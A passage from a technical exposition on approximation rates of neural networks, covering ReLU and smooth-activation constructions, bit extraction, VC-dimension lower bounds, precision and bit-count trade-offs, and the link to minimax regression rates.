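Each term of this sum is a Taylor coefficient times a product of at most d + k simple factors. The network computes all these products in parallel, and the output layer multiplies them by the coefficients and adds them up. Far from its grid point, a product has a factor equal to zero, so the network's output for it is exactly zero. If these outputs were only approximately zero, the small errors of many thousands of irrelevant products would add up.

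Only the weights of the output layer depend on the target, and they are its Taylor coefficients. The weights therefore depend continuously on the target, so this network cannot achieve a better rate than W^(-s/d).

To keep the total error at ε, the network must compute each product to within a constant times ε, and this accuracy determines its depth. Each further composition divides the error of the square by four, so about ½ log₂(1/ε) compositions are enough, or 9 for an error of 10^(-6) and 19 for 10^(-12). The grid needs about ε^(-d/s) products, and each takes a number of parameters proportional to log(1/ε). The total number of parameters is of order ε^(-d/s) · log(1/ε), so the network falls short of the classical rate by a logarithmic factor.

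### Removing the logarithm

The extra factor arises because the network repeats the same arithmetic at each grid point. For two variables, s = 2 and K = 100, there are 10,201 grid points with three coefficients each, so the network contains 30,603 separate products. But at any one input, at most four grid points have a nonzero weight.

Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk separate looking up the coefficients from evaluating the polynomial. For the example, the network computes

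c_0(x) + c_1(x) · (x_1 − a_1(x)) + c_2(x) · (x_2 − a_2(x)),

where a(x) is the grid point responsible for x and the c_i(x) are its coefficients. These lookup functions are constant around each grid point. A piecewise linear function can take any prescribed constant value around each of a set of points, provided that the neighbourhoods do not overlap. So the grid points have to form 3^d groups, here nine, with each group taking every third point in each direction. Every group has its own lookup functions, which cost a fixed number of parameters per grid point, and one polynomial evaluator with about log W parameters. Between the neighbourhoods of a group, its lookup functions return meaningless values, but the group's weight is zero there. The example needs nine evaluators instead of 30,603 separate products. The total number of parameters is of order W + log W, and the error is of order W^(-s/d)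 with no logarithm, still with continuous weight assignment.

Sharing the evaluators also shows that the depth need not grow with the accuracy. Because only a few evaluators are needed, each can be wide. With a fixed number L of layers and N units in each, a sawtooth can have about N^L pieces, which gives an error of order N^(-2L) for the square. This falls below the error of the grid once L exceeds a constant multiple of s/d, and Petersen and Zech note that a depth of this order is sufficient. Nagler proves an error of order (N² log N)^(-s/d) for networks of width N whose depth depends only on s and d. Such a network has about N² parameters, so its error is slightly below the classical one. Achieving this requires packing the coefficients tightly (bit extraction).

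For Lipschitz functions of one variable, Yarotsky also used fewer parameters than the grid, by a logarithmic factor, by letting the connections between units depend on the target. The network first joins the target's values at widely spaced points with straight lines. In each interval, the remainder is close to one of at most 3^m zigzag patterns of m steps. The network contains each pattern only once and connects each interval to the pattern that fits it. For an error of 10^(-6), this takes about 286,000 intervals and, with m = 7, at most 2,187 patterns. The number of parameters is of order 1/(ε log(1/ε)), which is less than the 1/ε required when the weights depend continuously on the target. This does not contradict the lower bound, because part of the information about the target is in the connections.

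### Why a fixed depth limits ReLU networks

The depth has to grow at least with the smoothness. If a ReLU network with one input has L layers and U units in total, its output has at most (2U)^L straight pieces, so one piece on the unit interval is at least (2U)^(-L) long. On an interval of length h, the curve x² deviates from every straight line by at least h²/8 somewhere. The error for x² is therefore at least

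(2U)^(-2L) / 8.

For a single layer, this lower bound is 1/(32U²). Joining points on the parabola with line segments gives an error of 1/(4U²), so the bound has the right order in U. Yarotsky proves the same bound, with a different constant, for every nonlinear function with a continuous second derivative.

Depth makes a much larger difference for targets that are smoother than any Hölder class requires. Petersen and Zech show this for analytic functions of one variable, such as the sine or the exponential function, which equal their Taylor series around every point. Deep ReLU networks with W parameters approximate these functions with an error of order exp(−β√W), where β depends on the function. If the networks have at most L layers, the error cannot fall faster than W^(-2L).

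### A single hidden layer with a smooth activation

In a network with one layer of N units, W is proportional to N, so the classical rate is N^(-s/d). Whether such a network reaches this rate depends on its activation function, which each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs.

Hrushikesh Mhaskar proved in 1996 that one layer is enough for every smoothness s if the activation function is infinitely differentiable and not a polynomial. The proof also goes through polynomials, but obtains them from the curvature of the activation function. Take softplus, ln(1 + e^t), which is a smooth relative of the ReLU. For small h,

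x² ≈ (4/h²) · [softplus(hx) + softplus(−hx) − 2 ln 2].

With h = 0.1, two units approximate x² between −1 and 1 with an error of at most 0.0004, using output weights of 400. With h = 0.01, the error falls to 0.000004 and the weights rise to 40,000. Two units can reach any accuracy if h is small enough. With ReLU units, the expression in brackets, without the constant, would be h|x|, which has a corner at x = 0, where the parabola curves smoothly.

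Higher powers work the same way with more units. A polynomial of degree n in d variables is a sum of one-variable polynomials along roughly n^(d−1) directions. Each of these takes n + 1 units, so the whole polynomial takes about n^d. Polynomials of degree n approximate the Hölder ball with an error of order n^(-s), which is N^(-s/d) in terms of the number of units N = n^d.

The drawback is that the weights can be very large. The formula for x^n divides by h^n, so with h = 0.01 the weights for x^5 are around 10^10 or larger, and they multiply tiny differences between almost equal numbers. Mhaskar's theorem gives no bound on the weights.

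### A single hidden layer of ReLU units

Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks*, study the activation functions max(z, 0)^k, which include the ReLU (k = 1). For inputs in a ball, they prove that a single layer of N units has a worst-case error of order N^(-s/d) on the Hölder ball as long as

s < (d + 2k + 1)/2.

For the ReLU (k = 1), the limit on the smoothness s is (d + 3)/2, or 6.5 in ten dimensions. For smoother targets, the proven error is of order N^(-1/2 − (2k+1)/(2d)) and no longer improves with s.

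The proof represents functions by infinitely wide networks, which are integrals over all possible units, without using a grid or approximate multiplication. It measures the total size M of the output weights. Functions with s above the limit have an exact representation with bounded M. For rougher functions the representation is only approximate. Its error falls as M grows, but more slowly the rougher the functions are. The proof then replaces the integral by N units. Drawing them at random would give the usual sampling error, proportional to M · N^(-1/2), and a more careful choice improves this to M · N^(-1/2 − (2k+1)/(2d)). Balancing the two errors gives the rate N^(-s/d), with M of order N^((d+2k+1−2s)/(2d)). For Lipschitz functions of ten variables and ReLU units, M is of order N^0.55, or about 2,000 for a million units, up to a constant.

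No choice of weights beats the classical rate by more than a logarithmic factor. Yang and Zhou prove this using the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. The pseudo-dimension of a single layer of N units is at most of order N log N, so the error is at least of order (N log N)^(-s/d), whether or not the weights depend continuously on the target.

Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk's statement that ReLU networks with a single hidden layer cannot achieve the rate s/d is correct only for sufficiently smooth targets, so it does not contradict these results. Counting straight pieces shows that the error of such a network on any curved function with a continuous second derivative is at least a constant times N^(-2), which makes the rate s/d impossible when s/d is greater than 2.

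| Dimension d | One ReLU layer reaches N^(-s/d) for s below | It cannot reach N^(-s/d) for s above | Exponent proved for very smooth targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 20 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 51.5 | 200 | 0.515 |

The two limits coincide in one dimension, but in higher dimensions the two arguments leave a gap, from s = 6.5 to s = 20 when d = 10. Yang and Zhou remark that a smoothness below (d + 3)/2 is a reasonable assumption because the dimension is large in practical machine learning. For s = 2 in ten dimensions, depth does not improve the rate with continuous weight assignment, and a single layer of ReLU units is as good as Yarotsky's deep network.

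### Constant depth for every smoothness

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks*, asked whether smooth activation functions can keep the advantage of Mhaskar's theorem without uncontrolled weights. Their result covers activation functions that are infinitely differentiable, not polynomials, Lipschitz, and close to either the ReLU or a step from 0 to 1. These include the sigmoid and GELU, a smoothed ReLU common in language models. With any of these functions, a fully connected network with five hidden layers reaches the classical rate W^(-s/d) for every s when the error is an average square, and six hidden layers are enough for the uniform error. (The paper also counts the output layer, so it gives six and seven.) The depth does not depend on s, d or the accuracy.

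The network locates the input in two steps, first in a coarse cell and then in a fine cell within it. For one variable, suppose there are 100 fine cells of length 0.01, each with its own coefficients. At x = 0.537, about ten units determine that x lies in the coarse cell from 0.5 to 0.6. The next layer computes the position within that cell, 0.037, and another ten units determine that this lies in the fine cell from 0.03 to 0.04. The 100 values of a coefficient are stored as the entries of the 10 × 10 weight matrix between two layers. The coarse cell narrows these to ten candidates, one for each fine cell, and the fine cell determines which one is used. In general, a width of order K^d is enough for K^(2d) cells. The cells have sides of length 1/K², so the error is of order K^(-2s). Since W is of order K^(2d), this is of order W^(-s/d). The products and powers come from finite differences,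 as with softplus.

Smooth units can only approximate the sharp borders between cells, so the output is wrong in narrow bands around them. Making the bands narrow is enough to control the average error. To control the uniform error, Liu and colleagues combine 2^d copies of the network with shifted grids, and an additional layer gives each copy zero weight inside its own bands.

ReLU networks of a fixed depth cannot match the classical rate for every smoothness s. For targets of one variable, Liu and colleagues prove that the error of a fully connected ReLU network with L layers of units falls no faster than W^(-L), up to logarithms, however smooth the targets are. For example, with L = 3 and s = 5, the exponent is at most 3, while the classical rate has exponent 5.

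The weights in the smooth networks are bounded by a power of 1/ε, but the power can be large. For d = 10 and s = 2, the bound for the uniform error is of order ε^(-35), or 10^70 at ε = 0.01. This is only an upper bound, and smaller weights may be enough. Even with weights this large, the number of digits per weight grows only like log(1/ε), so the total number of bits exceeds the metric entropy of the Hölder ball by no more than a logarithmic factor.

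## How do deep networks exceed the classical rate, and what does that cost?

In a method with the classical rate, each parameter stores one coefficient of one cell and needs only O(log W) digits. A network can use fewer parameters if each weight stores the coefficients of many cells. The network must then separate these coefficients using only weighted sums and the function max(z, 0), which depth makes possible.

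### Reading digits out of a weight

Suppose a weight stores the binary digits 1, 0, 1, 1 as the number 0.6875, which is 0.1011 in binary. The first digit is 1 exactly when the number is at least ½. Doubling the number and subtracting the first digit moves the other digits one place left, so the same test then gives the second digit.

| Step | Number z | Digit (1 if z ≥ ½) | Passed on: 2z − digit |
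|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6875 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Each step takes a fixed number of layers. Peter Bartlett, Vitaly Maiorov and Ron Meir introduced this procedure, bit extraction, in 1998 to show how many sign patterns a deep network can produce.

The output of a ReLU network cannot jump from 0 to 1 at z = ½, but it can rise steeply just before it:

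max(16z − 7, 0) − max(16z − 8, 0).

This expression is 0 up to z = 7/16 and 1 from z = 8/16. It gives the correct digit because z is always a multiple of 1/16. With m digits the slope has to be 2^m, so a string of 100 digits needs weights of about 10^30.

Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei (2024), in *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks*, avoided the large weights by writing the same binary digits in base 3. The string 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1/3 + 0/9 + 1/27 + 1/81, or about 0.383. Since the digit 2 never occurs, numbers that start with 0 are at most 1/6 and numbers that start with 1 are at least 1/3. For such a number z, max(6z − 1, 0) − max(6z − 2, 0) gives the first digit, and 3z minus that digit gives the number that holds the remaining digits. The steepest slope of this expression is 6, however long the string is. The weight that holds the string must still be precise enough to preserve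 every digit. With 100 digits, a change of about 2 × 10^(-48) can alter the last one.

### Two scales and the doubled rate

With 10,000 cells, the values of a Lipschitz function of one variable at the cell centres, rounded to multiples of 0.0001, again change by at most one step from cell to cell. The cells form 100 blocks of 100. For each block the network stores two numbers, the rounded value in the first cell and a 99-digit code in which 0, 1 and 2 stand for the changes −1, 0 and 1.

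To compute the output at x, the network looks up the two numbers for the block that contains x and finds the number of changes, j, between the start of the block and the cell of x. A chain of layers then reads the code digit by digit and adds up the first j digits. For each digit, one unit computes max(digit + 2g − 2, 0), where g is 1 for the first j digits and 0 for the others. This leaves the first j digits unchanged and replaces the others with 0. Subtracting j from the total gives the net change since the start of the block. The cell width and the rounding each add at most 0.00005 to the error.

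With C blocks of m cells, the lookup takes a number of parameters proportional to C and the decoder a number proportional to m. Together they cover C · m cells. Choosing C and m both of order W gives about W² cells for W parameters. In d dimensions this means K^d is of order W², and the error K^(-s) becomes

W^(-2s/d).

This is the doubled rate, but because of the constants, the network needs fewer parameters than the grid only when the grid is large. A fully connected decoder with ten units per layer has 110 parameters in each layer, so 100 layers have 11,000 parameters, more than the 10,000 numbers in the plain grid. With a million blocks of a million cells, the network has roughly 10^8 parameters and the grid has 10^12 numbers.

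Dmitry Yarotsky proved the doubled rate for s up to 1 in 2018, and Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk extended it to every smoothness. In their construction, each block is a small region of the cube, and the network visits its cells in an order that makes consecutive cells neighbours. The network gets the next cell's Taylor coefficients from the current cell's, using a correction from a fixed, finite list, so each cell again needs only a bounded number of digits. Siegel (2024), in *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, obtained the same exponent for Sobolev and Besov classes and for average errors, with networks of width 25d + 31. Some of these classes bound only an average of the derivatives, so the grid must adapt to the target function, and the network must decode long lists of integers that are mostly zero.

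The lookup functions jump at the borders between cells, so the network's output is wrong in narrow bands there. Nagler fixes this by evaluating the network at 2d + 1 points close to x, shifted by equal steps along the diagonal of the cube. The bands are so narrow and so far apart that in each coordinate at most one of the shifted points lies in a band. At most d of the 2d + 1 values are therefore wrong, so their median is accurate. Earlier constructions needed 3^d copies of the network, which for d = 10 means 59,049 copies instead of 21.

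Ignoring constants, a network with 50^5 parameters, about 310 million, can cover the 50^10 cells of the ten-variable example, but it has about as many layers as parameters, and each code has about that many digits.

### Why the exponent cannot more than double

The VC dimension of a network architecture is the largest number of points at which its output can take every pattern of signs, with the weights chosen separately for each pattern. An upper bound on the VC dimension gives a lower bound on the error, through the bumps used in the lower-bound proofs. For every pattern of signs on K^d cells, the Hölder ball contains a function that equals bK^(-s) or −bK^(-s) at the centre of each cell, according to the sign. If the architecture can approximate all these functions with an error below bK^(-s), its output can take the correct sign at every centre, so its VC dimension is at least K^d. So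 the worst-case error is at least bK^(-s) whenever K^d exceeds the VC dimension.

For ReLU networks, Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum showed in 1995 that the VC dimension is at most of order W². The proof counts sign patterns. Fix m input points and let the weights vary. Once we know which of the U units are active at a given point, the output there is a polynomial in the weights. There are at most 2^U combinations of active units for each point, so the signs of roughly m · U · 2^U polynomials in W variables determine the signs of all m outputs. A classical theorem bounds the number of sign patterns of q polynomials of degree D in W variables by (constant · qD/W)^W. All 2^m patterns can occur only if

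2^m ≤ (constant · m · U · 2^U · L / W)^W.

Taking logarithms shows that m is at most of order W · U. Every unit has at least one parameter of its own, so W · U is at most W². K^d is therefore at most of order W², and no ReLU network has an error below a constant times W^(-2s/d). This holds even if the weights are arbitrarily large and precise and depend on the target in any way. The same limit on the exponent applies to networks with any piecewise polynomial activation function that has finitely many pieces.

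Bartlett and colleagues later proved a second bound, of order W · L · log W. It implies that the error is at least of order (W · L · log W)^(-s/d), so a network with a fixed number of layers can improve on the classical rate by at most a logarithmic factor. Siegel proved the corresponding lower bounds for average errors.

### The phase diagram

Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk combine these results into a diagram of all approximation rates p that ReLU networks can reach. For an error of order W^(-p), a network needs about W^(pd/s) cells. With W codes, each code describes about W^(pd/s − 1) cells, and the decoder needs about that many layers. The table uses s = 1, d = 2 and a million parameters as an example and leaves out constants.

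| Rate p | Weight assignment | Layers | Digits per weight | Example: error | Example: layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s/d | can be continuous | fixed number | order log W | 10^(-3) | fixed number |
| between s/d and 2s/d | discontinuous | about W^(pd/s − 1) | about W^(pd/s − 1) | 3 × 10^(-5) for p = ¾ | 1,000 |
| 2s/d | discontinuous | about W | about W | 10^(-6) | 1,000,000 |
| above 2s/d | impossible | | | | |

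The networks in the middle rows need discontinuous weight assignment because continuous assignment limits the rate to s/d. They need depth because of the second VC bound, which matches the construction up to a logarithmic factor. The metric entropy of the Hölder ball determines the number of digits per weight, since dividing the ε^(-d/s) bits among the codes gives each about as many digits as the decoder has layers. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk also show that a plain fully connected network of width 2d + 10 reaches the doubled rate for every smoothness s, up to a logarithmic factor, so the architecture doesn't have to depend on s.

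The diagram is the same for all continuous activation functions made of finitely many polynomial pieces, apart from the exact endpoint 2s/d. Any activation function with a curved point also reaches all rates below 2s/d. For the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(-x)), the known VC bound is of order W^4, which rules out only rates above 4s/d. Nobody knows whether sigmoid networks can reach rates between 2s/d and 4s/d, but they cannot if the growth of their weights is mildly limited. Periodic activation functions allow a much faster lookup, and the rate then has no such upper limit.

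Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk expect networks in the discontinuous range to be hard to train with gradient methods. These methods change the weights in small steps, but a small change in the target can require completely different codes.

### One formula for width and depth

In October 2026 Nagler proved a bound that covers every combination of width and depth. For every s and d there is a constant A such that ReLU networks of width at most A · N and depth at most A · L, with all weights between −1 and 1, have a worst-case error on the Hölder ball of order

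(N² L² log N)^(-s/d).

The theorem holds for all N ≥ 2 and L ≥ 1. A matching lower bound shows that no network of width N and depth L does better by more than a constant factor, even if its weights can grow as fast as a fixed power of N.

We can see where the formula comes from by counting digits. A network of width N and depth L has about N² weights per layer, so it can store about N²L codes. Each layer can extract about log N digits from a code, because its N units can distinguish about N different numbers. L layers can therefore extract about L log N digits from each code, and the whole network can retrieve about N²L² log N digits. If each cell uses a fixed number of digits, the number of cells K^d is also about N²L² log N.

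The number of parameters W is of order N²L, so the error is also of order

(W · L · log N)^(-s/d).

If the depth is fixed, log N is proportional to log W and the error is (W log W)^(-s/d), which is the classical rate with a small logarithmic improvement. If the width is fixed, L is proportional to W and the error is W^(-2s/d), which is the doubled rate. The table shows three ways to allocate a million parameters for s = 1 and d = 2, again without constants.

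| Width N | Depth L | Error | Binary digits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.8 × 10^(-4) | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.7 × 10^(-5) | 660 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 6.6 × 10^(-6) | 33,000 |

Zuowei Shen, Haizhao Yang and Shijun Zhang had already reached the same error in 2022 for s up to 1, but with weights that grow exponentially with the depth. For s above 1, the best previous error was (N²L²)^(-s/d), without the logarithm. It is still unknown whether unrestricted weights could reduce the error when the width grows and the depth grows faster than every power of the width. In that case, the known upper and lower bounds on the VC dimension differ, so they don't rule out an improvement.

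### Storing differences of differences

The logarithm was missing for s above 1 because the earlier networks stored every Taylor coefficient separately. Each value must be accurate to K^(-s), which takes about s · log K digits. For s up to 1, storing the changes between neighbouring cells avoids this growth, as in the example with the digits 0, 1 and 2. For s = 2, neighbouring values can differ by 1/K, which is K times the required accuracy of 1/K², so the number of digits for each change still grows like log K.

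Nagler stores the differences of the differences. Take f(x) = x²/2 and K = 100, and write the values at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on in units of 0.0001, rounded down:

0, 0, 2, 4, 8, 12, 18, …

The differences are 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, …, and they reach about 100 near x = 1. The second differences are 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, and they stay small across the whole interval. For every function in the Hölder ball with s = 2, the slope changes by at most 1/K from one grid point to the next, so the second differences of the values are at most 1/K², which is one unit. After rounding, they are whole numbers between −2 and 2, so one digit with five possible values is enough for each cell. For general s, the differences of order ⌈s⌉ (s rounded up) have this property.

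The network recovers the values with two running totals. It adds each second difference to the current first difference, then adds the result to the current value. Because the rounded values are whole numbers, the sums are exact and the rounding errors don't accumulate. The derivatives of f used as Taylor coefficients are less smooth than f but need less accuracy, so lower-order differences suffice for them.

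Summing a long block in one step would need very large weights, because an early second difference contributes to all later values, and its contribution grows with distance. Nagler cuts each block into L short segments of about log N cells. Only the running totals pass from one segment to the next, so the weights inside the network stay small.

In more than one dimension the cells do not form a single sequence. Going through the grid row by row causes a jump at the end of each row, which makes the higher differences large. No other order avoids this problem. For f(x) = x_1, the second differences of the grid values are multiples of 1/K, so they can be much smaller than 1/K only if they are all zero. The sequence would then be constant or never repeat a value. But x_1 takes more than one value on the grid, and each value occurs many times. Nagler therefore inserts extra points between the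 rows and fills them with a smooth polynomial that joins the end of one row to the start of the next. This roughly doubles the length of the sequence.

### Small weights with many digits

Nagler's weights are at most 1 in absolute value, but this does not limit their number of digits, so a weight such as 0.383… can hold a code of any length. Large ReLU weights can also be made smaller by rescaling, because max(rz, 0) = r · max(z, 0) for every positive r. We can divide all the weights of a network by r and multiply the output by the missing factor in a few extra layers. Nagler first builds networks with weights up to order N, then uses this rescaling to reduce them to at most 1 without changing the order of the width or depth.

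How many digits matter depends on how strongly the network magnifies small changes. Mao and Xu show that changing every weight by at most δ changes the output by at most

(L + 1) · (N + 1)^(L+1) · B^(L+1) · δ,

where B bounds the size of the weights. With B = 1 and N = L = 100, the factor in front of δ is about 10^204. To be safe, we would have to store each weight to more than 200 decimal places, about 680 binary digits.

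This is an upper bound on the precision, and a network might need less. But Ou and Bölcskei, in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (2024), prove that for N and L of at least 60 the bound has the right order. The number of bits needed to describe any network in the class to accuracy ε is, up to constant factors,

N²L · log( (N + 1)^L B^L / ε ).

For B = 1, this comes to L · log(N + 1) + log(1/ε) bits for each of the N²L weights. Allowing larger weights adds L · log B bits per weight. For weights up to a fixed power of N, the extra bits change only the constant, so Nagler's lower bound also covers such weights.

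Ou and colleagues study how well networks approximate Lipschitz functions of one variable when each weight has exactly b binary digits after the point. When b is small, the coarseness of the weights limits the accuracy, and the error falls exponentially as b grows. In a middle range, the error falls like a power of b, and the network's total number of bits is within a constant factor of the minimum. Beyond that range, more digits do not reduce the error. They also show how to convert a network with high-precision weights into a deeper one with low-precision weights that computes the same function, while keeping memory use within a constant factor of the minimum.

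### Networks of fixed size

A ReLU network of fixed size has a limited number of flat pieces, so it cannot reach every accuracy, whatever its weights. Some other activation functions have no such limit. The three-parameter formula of Mao and Xu,

θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)),

shows how. With θ₃ just below 50, ⌊θ₃x⌋ is the number j of the cell that contains x, from 0 to 49. No weighted sum of cos 0, cos 1, …, cos 49 with whole-number weights is zero, unless all the weights are zero. A theorem of Leopold Kronecker then implies that, for a suitable θ₂, the 50 angles θ₂ cos(j) come as close as we like to any 50 prescribed angles, up to full turns. With θ₁ = 1, the outer cosine converts these angles into any 50 values between −1 and 1.

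The drawback is that θ₂ may have to be very large. The cosine of a random angle is within 0.01 of a given value with probability at least 0.0064. For 50 values at once, the probability could be as low as 10^(-110), so we may have to search up to about θ₂ = 10^110 to find a suitable number. That number would have about 110 digits before the decimal point, comparable to the 150-digit code for the same table.

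Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*, determined how small such a network can be. For d ≥ 2 inputs, d + 1 units are enough to approximate every continuous function to any accuracy. With practically any activation function, d units are too few at any depth. If the first layer has fewer than d units, the output never changes along some direction in the input space. If all d units are in one layer, the output is a sum of d functions that each depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs, and such sums cannot approximate every continuous function.

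The network with d + 1 units does the decoding in its activation function. For two inputs and ten cells per side, take x = (0.37, 0.82). The two units in the first layer round the inputs down to 3 and 8, and a weighted sum turns them into the address 3 + 11 · 8 = 91. The factor is 11 because an input of 1 has its own index. The single unit in the second layer applies the activation function to a stored whole number plus 91. The activation function is piecewise constant and lists the digits of every whole number in every base, so the result is the digit at position 91 of the target's code.

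One whole number thus holds almost all the information about the target. For the Hölder ball with s up to 1, a version that stores differences needs on the order of ε^(-d/s) bits, the same order as the metric entropy. For ten variables, the network has 11 units and 33 parameters, which must hold at least 8 × 10^16 bits in total for an error of 0.01. Cheng and colleagues also construct a network of d + 3 units with a simpler activation function, which rounds down nonnegative numbers and equals 2^t − 1 for negative t. Both networks have explicit formulas for their weights. For earlier fixed-size networks with simple activation functions, finding the weights was practically impossible even for small problems.

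### Does the gain survive a count in bits?

Mao and Xu argue that approximation methods should be compared by the number of bits they store, and that the apparent advantage of deep networks then disappears. It does disappear under this measure, because the metric entropy lower bound limits every method on the Hölder ball to the exponent s/d in the number of bits. Siegel likewise writes that the doubled rate comes "at the cost of parameters which are not encodable", meaning that no fixed number of bits per parameter is enough.

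For Sobolev classes and an average-square error, Mao and Xu obtain the exponent s/d in bits for grids and polynomials, up to a logarithm, but only 2s/(3d) for deep ReLU networks, which would make deep networks worse than grids. The lower exponent comes from the construction they start from, whose weights can be as large as 2^(constant · L). With weights that large, the general sensitivity bound requires on the order of L² digits per weight, or W² for fixed width. W weights then take W³ bits in total, so an error of W^(-2s/d) is (bits)^(-2s/(3d)). Mao and Xu remark that the bound on the weights may not be sharp and that a better construction could improve the exponent.

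Nagler's theorem provides such a construction for the Hölder ball. With weights of at most 1, the same sensitivity bound asks for only about L · log N digits per weight. The total is of order N²L² log N bits, and the error becomes

(number of bits)^(-s/d),

without any logarithm. This holds for every width and depth. In the table for a million parameters, the error multiplied by the square root of the total number of bits is 1.2 in all three rows. The networks of fixed depth are as efficient in bits as the very deep ones, and both do better than the plain grid by a logarithmic factor. Counting in bits therefore removes the advantage of depth but doesn't turn it into a disadvantage.

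### Exchanging width for precision

If only the total number of bits matters, it should be possible to exchange the number of weights for digits per weight at a fixed rate. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation*, prove this for networks of fixed depth and s up to 1, with the error measured as an average. Their activation function combines a triangular wave with an exponential piece. It is bounded and Lipschitz. If each weight has b binary digits, the optimal error is of order

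(N² b)^(-s/d)

for every width N from 2d + 3 upwards and every b from 2 upwards. Since the depth is fixed, N²b is the total number of bits. A network of width 1,000 with 100 digits per weight has the same order of error as one of width 100 with 10,000 digits per weight. At the other end, two digits per weight are enough, so that every weight is −1, 0 or 1.

A similar law holds for the size of the weights. If no weight exceeds T, the optimal error is of order (N² log(eNT))^(-s/d), so log T plays the role of the number of digits. To match the error of a network of width 1,000 with small weights, a network of width 100 would need weights of around 10^300, up to constants. These laws do not hold for ReLU networks of fixed depth. Their error is at least of order (N² log N)^(-s/d) even with unlimited weights, because scaling up the input adds oscillations to a wave but no linear pieces to a ReLU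 network.

Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations*, separates two quantities that a single parameter count mixes together. Suppose the network has P weights in total, but only M numbers depend on the target, and a fixed formula computes all the weights as weighted sums of these M numbers plus constants. For s up to 1 and M at least 4, the optimal uniform error of ReLU networks is of order

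(P · min(M, P))^(-s/d),

once P is large enough. If M equals P, this is the doubled rate. If M is 4, the error is still of order P^(-s/d), so four numbers per target are enough for the classical rate in the size of the network. These four numbers must then hold all the information about the target, which takes about P digits each. Zhang notes that the result relies on exact arithmetic with real numbers and on a discontinuous choice of the four numbers.

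### Which count fits which purpose

The relevant count for storing or sending a function is the number of bits, and the methods differ only in how they distribute the digits. The table gives orders of magnitude for the ten-variable example.

| Method | Numbers that hold the target | Digits in each | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 10^17 | 3 | none |
| Very deep ReLU network | 3 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^8 |
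| Network with 11 units | 1 | 10^17 | 2 |

On ordinary hardware every weight has the same fixed format, such as 32 bits, so the number of bits is proportional to the number of parameters and the classical rate is the correct benchmark. Bit extraction can still reduce the error by a constant factor. Using all 32 bits of each weight instead of one could reduce the error by a factor of up to 32^(s/d), ignoring constants. With s = 1, this factor is 32 in one dimension and 1.4 in ten dimensions.

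The number of parameters is again a misleading measure of evaluation time if the weights have many digits. Evaluating the grid approximation requires finding one cell and reading its entry. A network with the doubled rate passes a number with up to W digits through about W layers, which takes on the order of W² single-digit operations. The table also has W² cells, so one evaluation of the network takes about as much work as reading the entire table. In the ten-dimensional example, this is about 10^17 operations.

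If one system has to represent many functions, a fixed decoder that they share can be left out of the count because it is stored only once. Zhang's M is the number of values to store for each new function, but measuring the storage also requires counting their digits.

Unused precision is also a disadvantage when fitting a network to noisy data. According to Nagler, the statistical error of a fitted network grows with the metric entropy of the network class. Weights with more digits than the approximation needs enlarge the class without improving its best approximation.

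## What does the approximation rate imply for learning from data?

In regression, unlike in approximation, the target f is unknown, and the only information about it is a set of n noisy samples (X_1, Y_1), …, (X_n, Y_n) with

Y_i = f(X_i) + noise.

The inputs X_i are points in the unit cube, and the noise is independent from one sample to the next, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. An estimator is any rule that turns the n samples into a function. Its squared error is the squared difference between this function and f, averaged over new inputs and over the random samples. On the Hölder ball, the smallest worst-case squared error that any estimator can achieve is of order

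n^(-2s/(2s+d)).

This is the minimax regression rate. The classical rate s/d determines its exponent.

### Balancing two errors

Suppose f is a Lipschitz function of one variable, and we have n = 60,000 samples at evenly spaced inputs, with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1. A simple estimator cuts the interval into K cells and predicts the average of the Y values in each cell. Its approximation error is the mean squared error of the best constant in each cell, which is at most 1/(12K²). Its estimation error is the variance of an average of n/K noisy values, which is σ²K/n.

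| Cells K | Samples per cell | Squared approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,000 | 8.3 × 10^(-4) | 1.7 × 10^(-6) | 8.35 × 10^(-4) |
| 100 | 600 | 8.3 × 10^(-6) | 1.7 × 10^(-5) | 2.5 × 10^(-5) |
| 1,000 | 60 | 8.3 × 10^(-8) | 1.7 × 10^(-4) | 1.7 × 10^(-4) |

With 60,000 samples, the best choice is K = 100. With 60 samples, it is K = 10, and the total squared error is 2.5 × 10^(-3). A thousand times as much data therefore divides the squared error by 100, which matches the rate n^(-2/3).

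The same calculation works for every s and d. A method with W parameters and the classical rate has a squared approximation error of order W^(-2s/d). Fitting its W coefficients by least squares gives an estimation error of order W/n, since about n/W samples determine each coefficient. The sum

W^(-2s/d) + W/n

is smallest, up to a constant, when the two terms are equal. This happens at W = n^(d/(2s+d)), and both terms are then n^(-2s/(2s+d)). With fewer parameters the method cannot follow the target, and with more it fits the noise.

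For s = 2 and d = 20, the exponent is 4/24 and the rate is n^(-1/6). Halving the squared error takes 2^6 = 64 times as much data, and dividing it by ten takes a million times as much.

| Smoothness s | Dimension d | Squared error | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | n^(-2/3) | 2.8 times as much |
| 2 | 1 | n^(-4/5) | 2.4 times as much |
| 2 | 10 | n^(-2/7) | 11 times as much |
| 2 | 20 | n^(-1/6) | 64 times as much |
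| 2 | 100 | n^(-1/26) | 67 million times as much |

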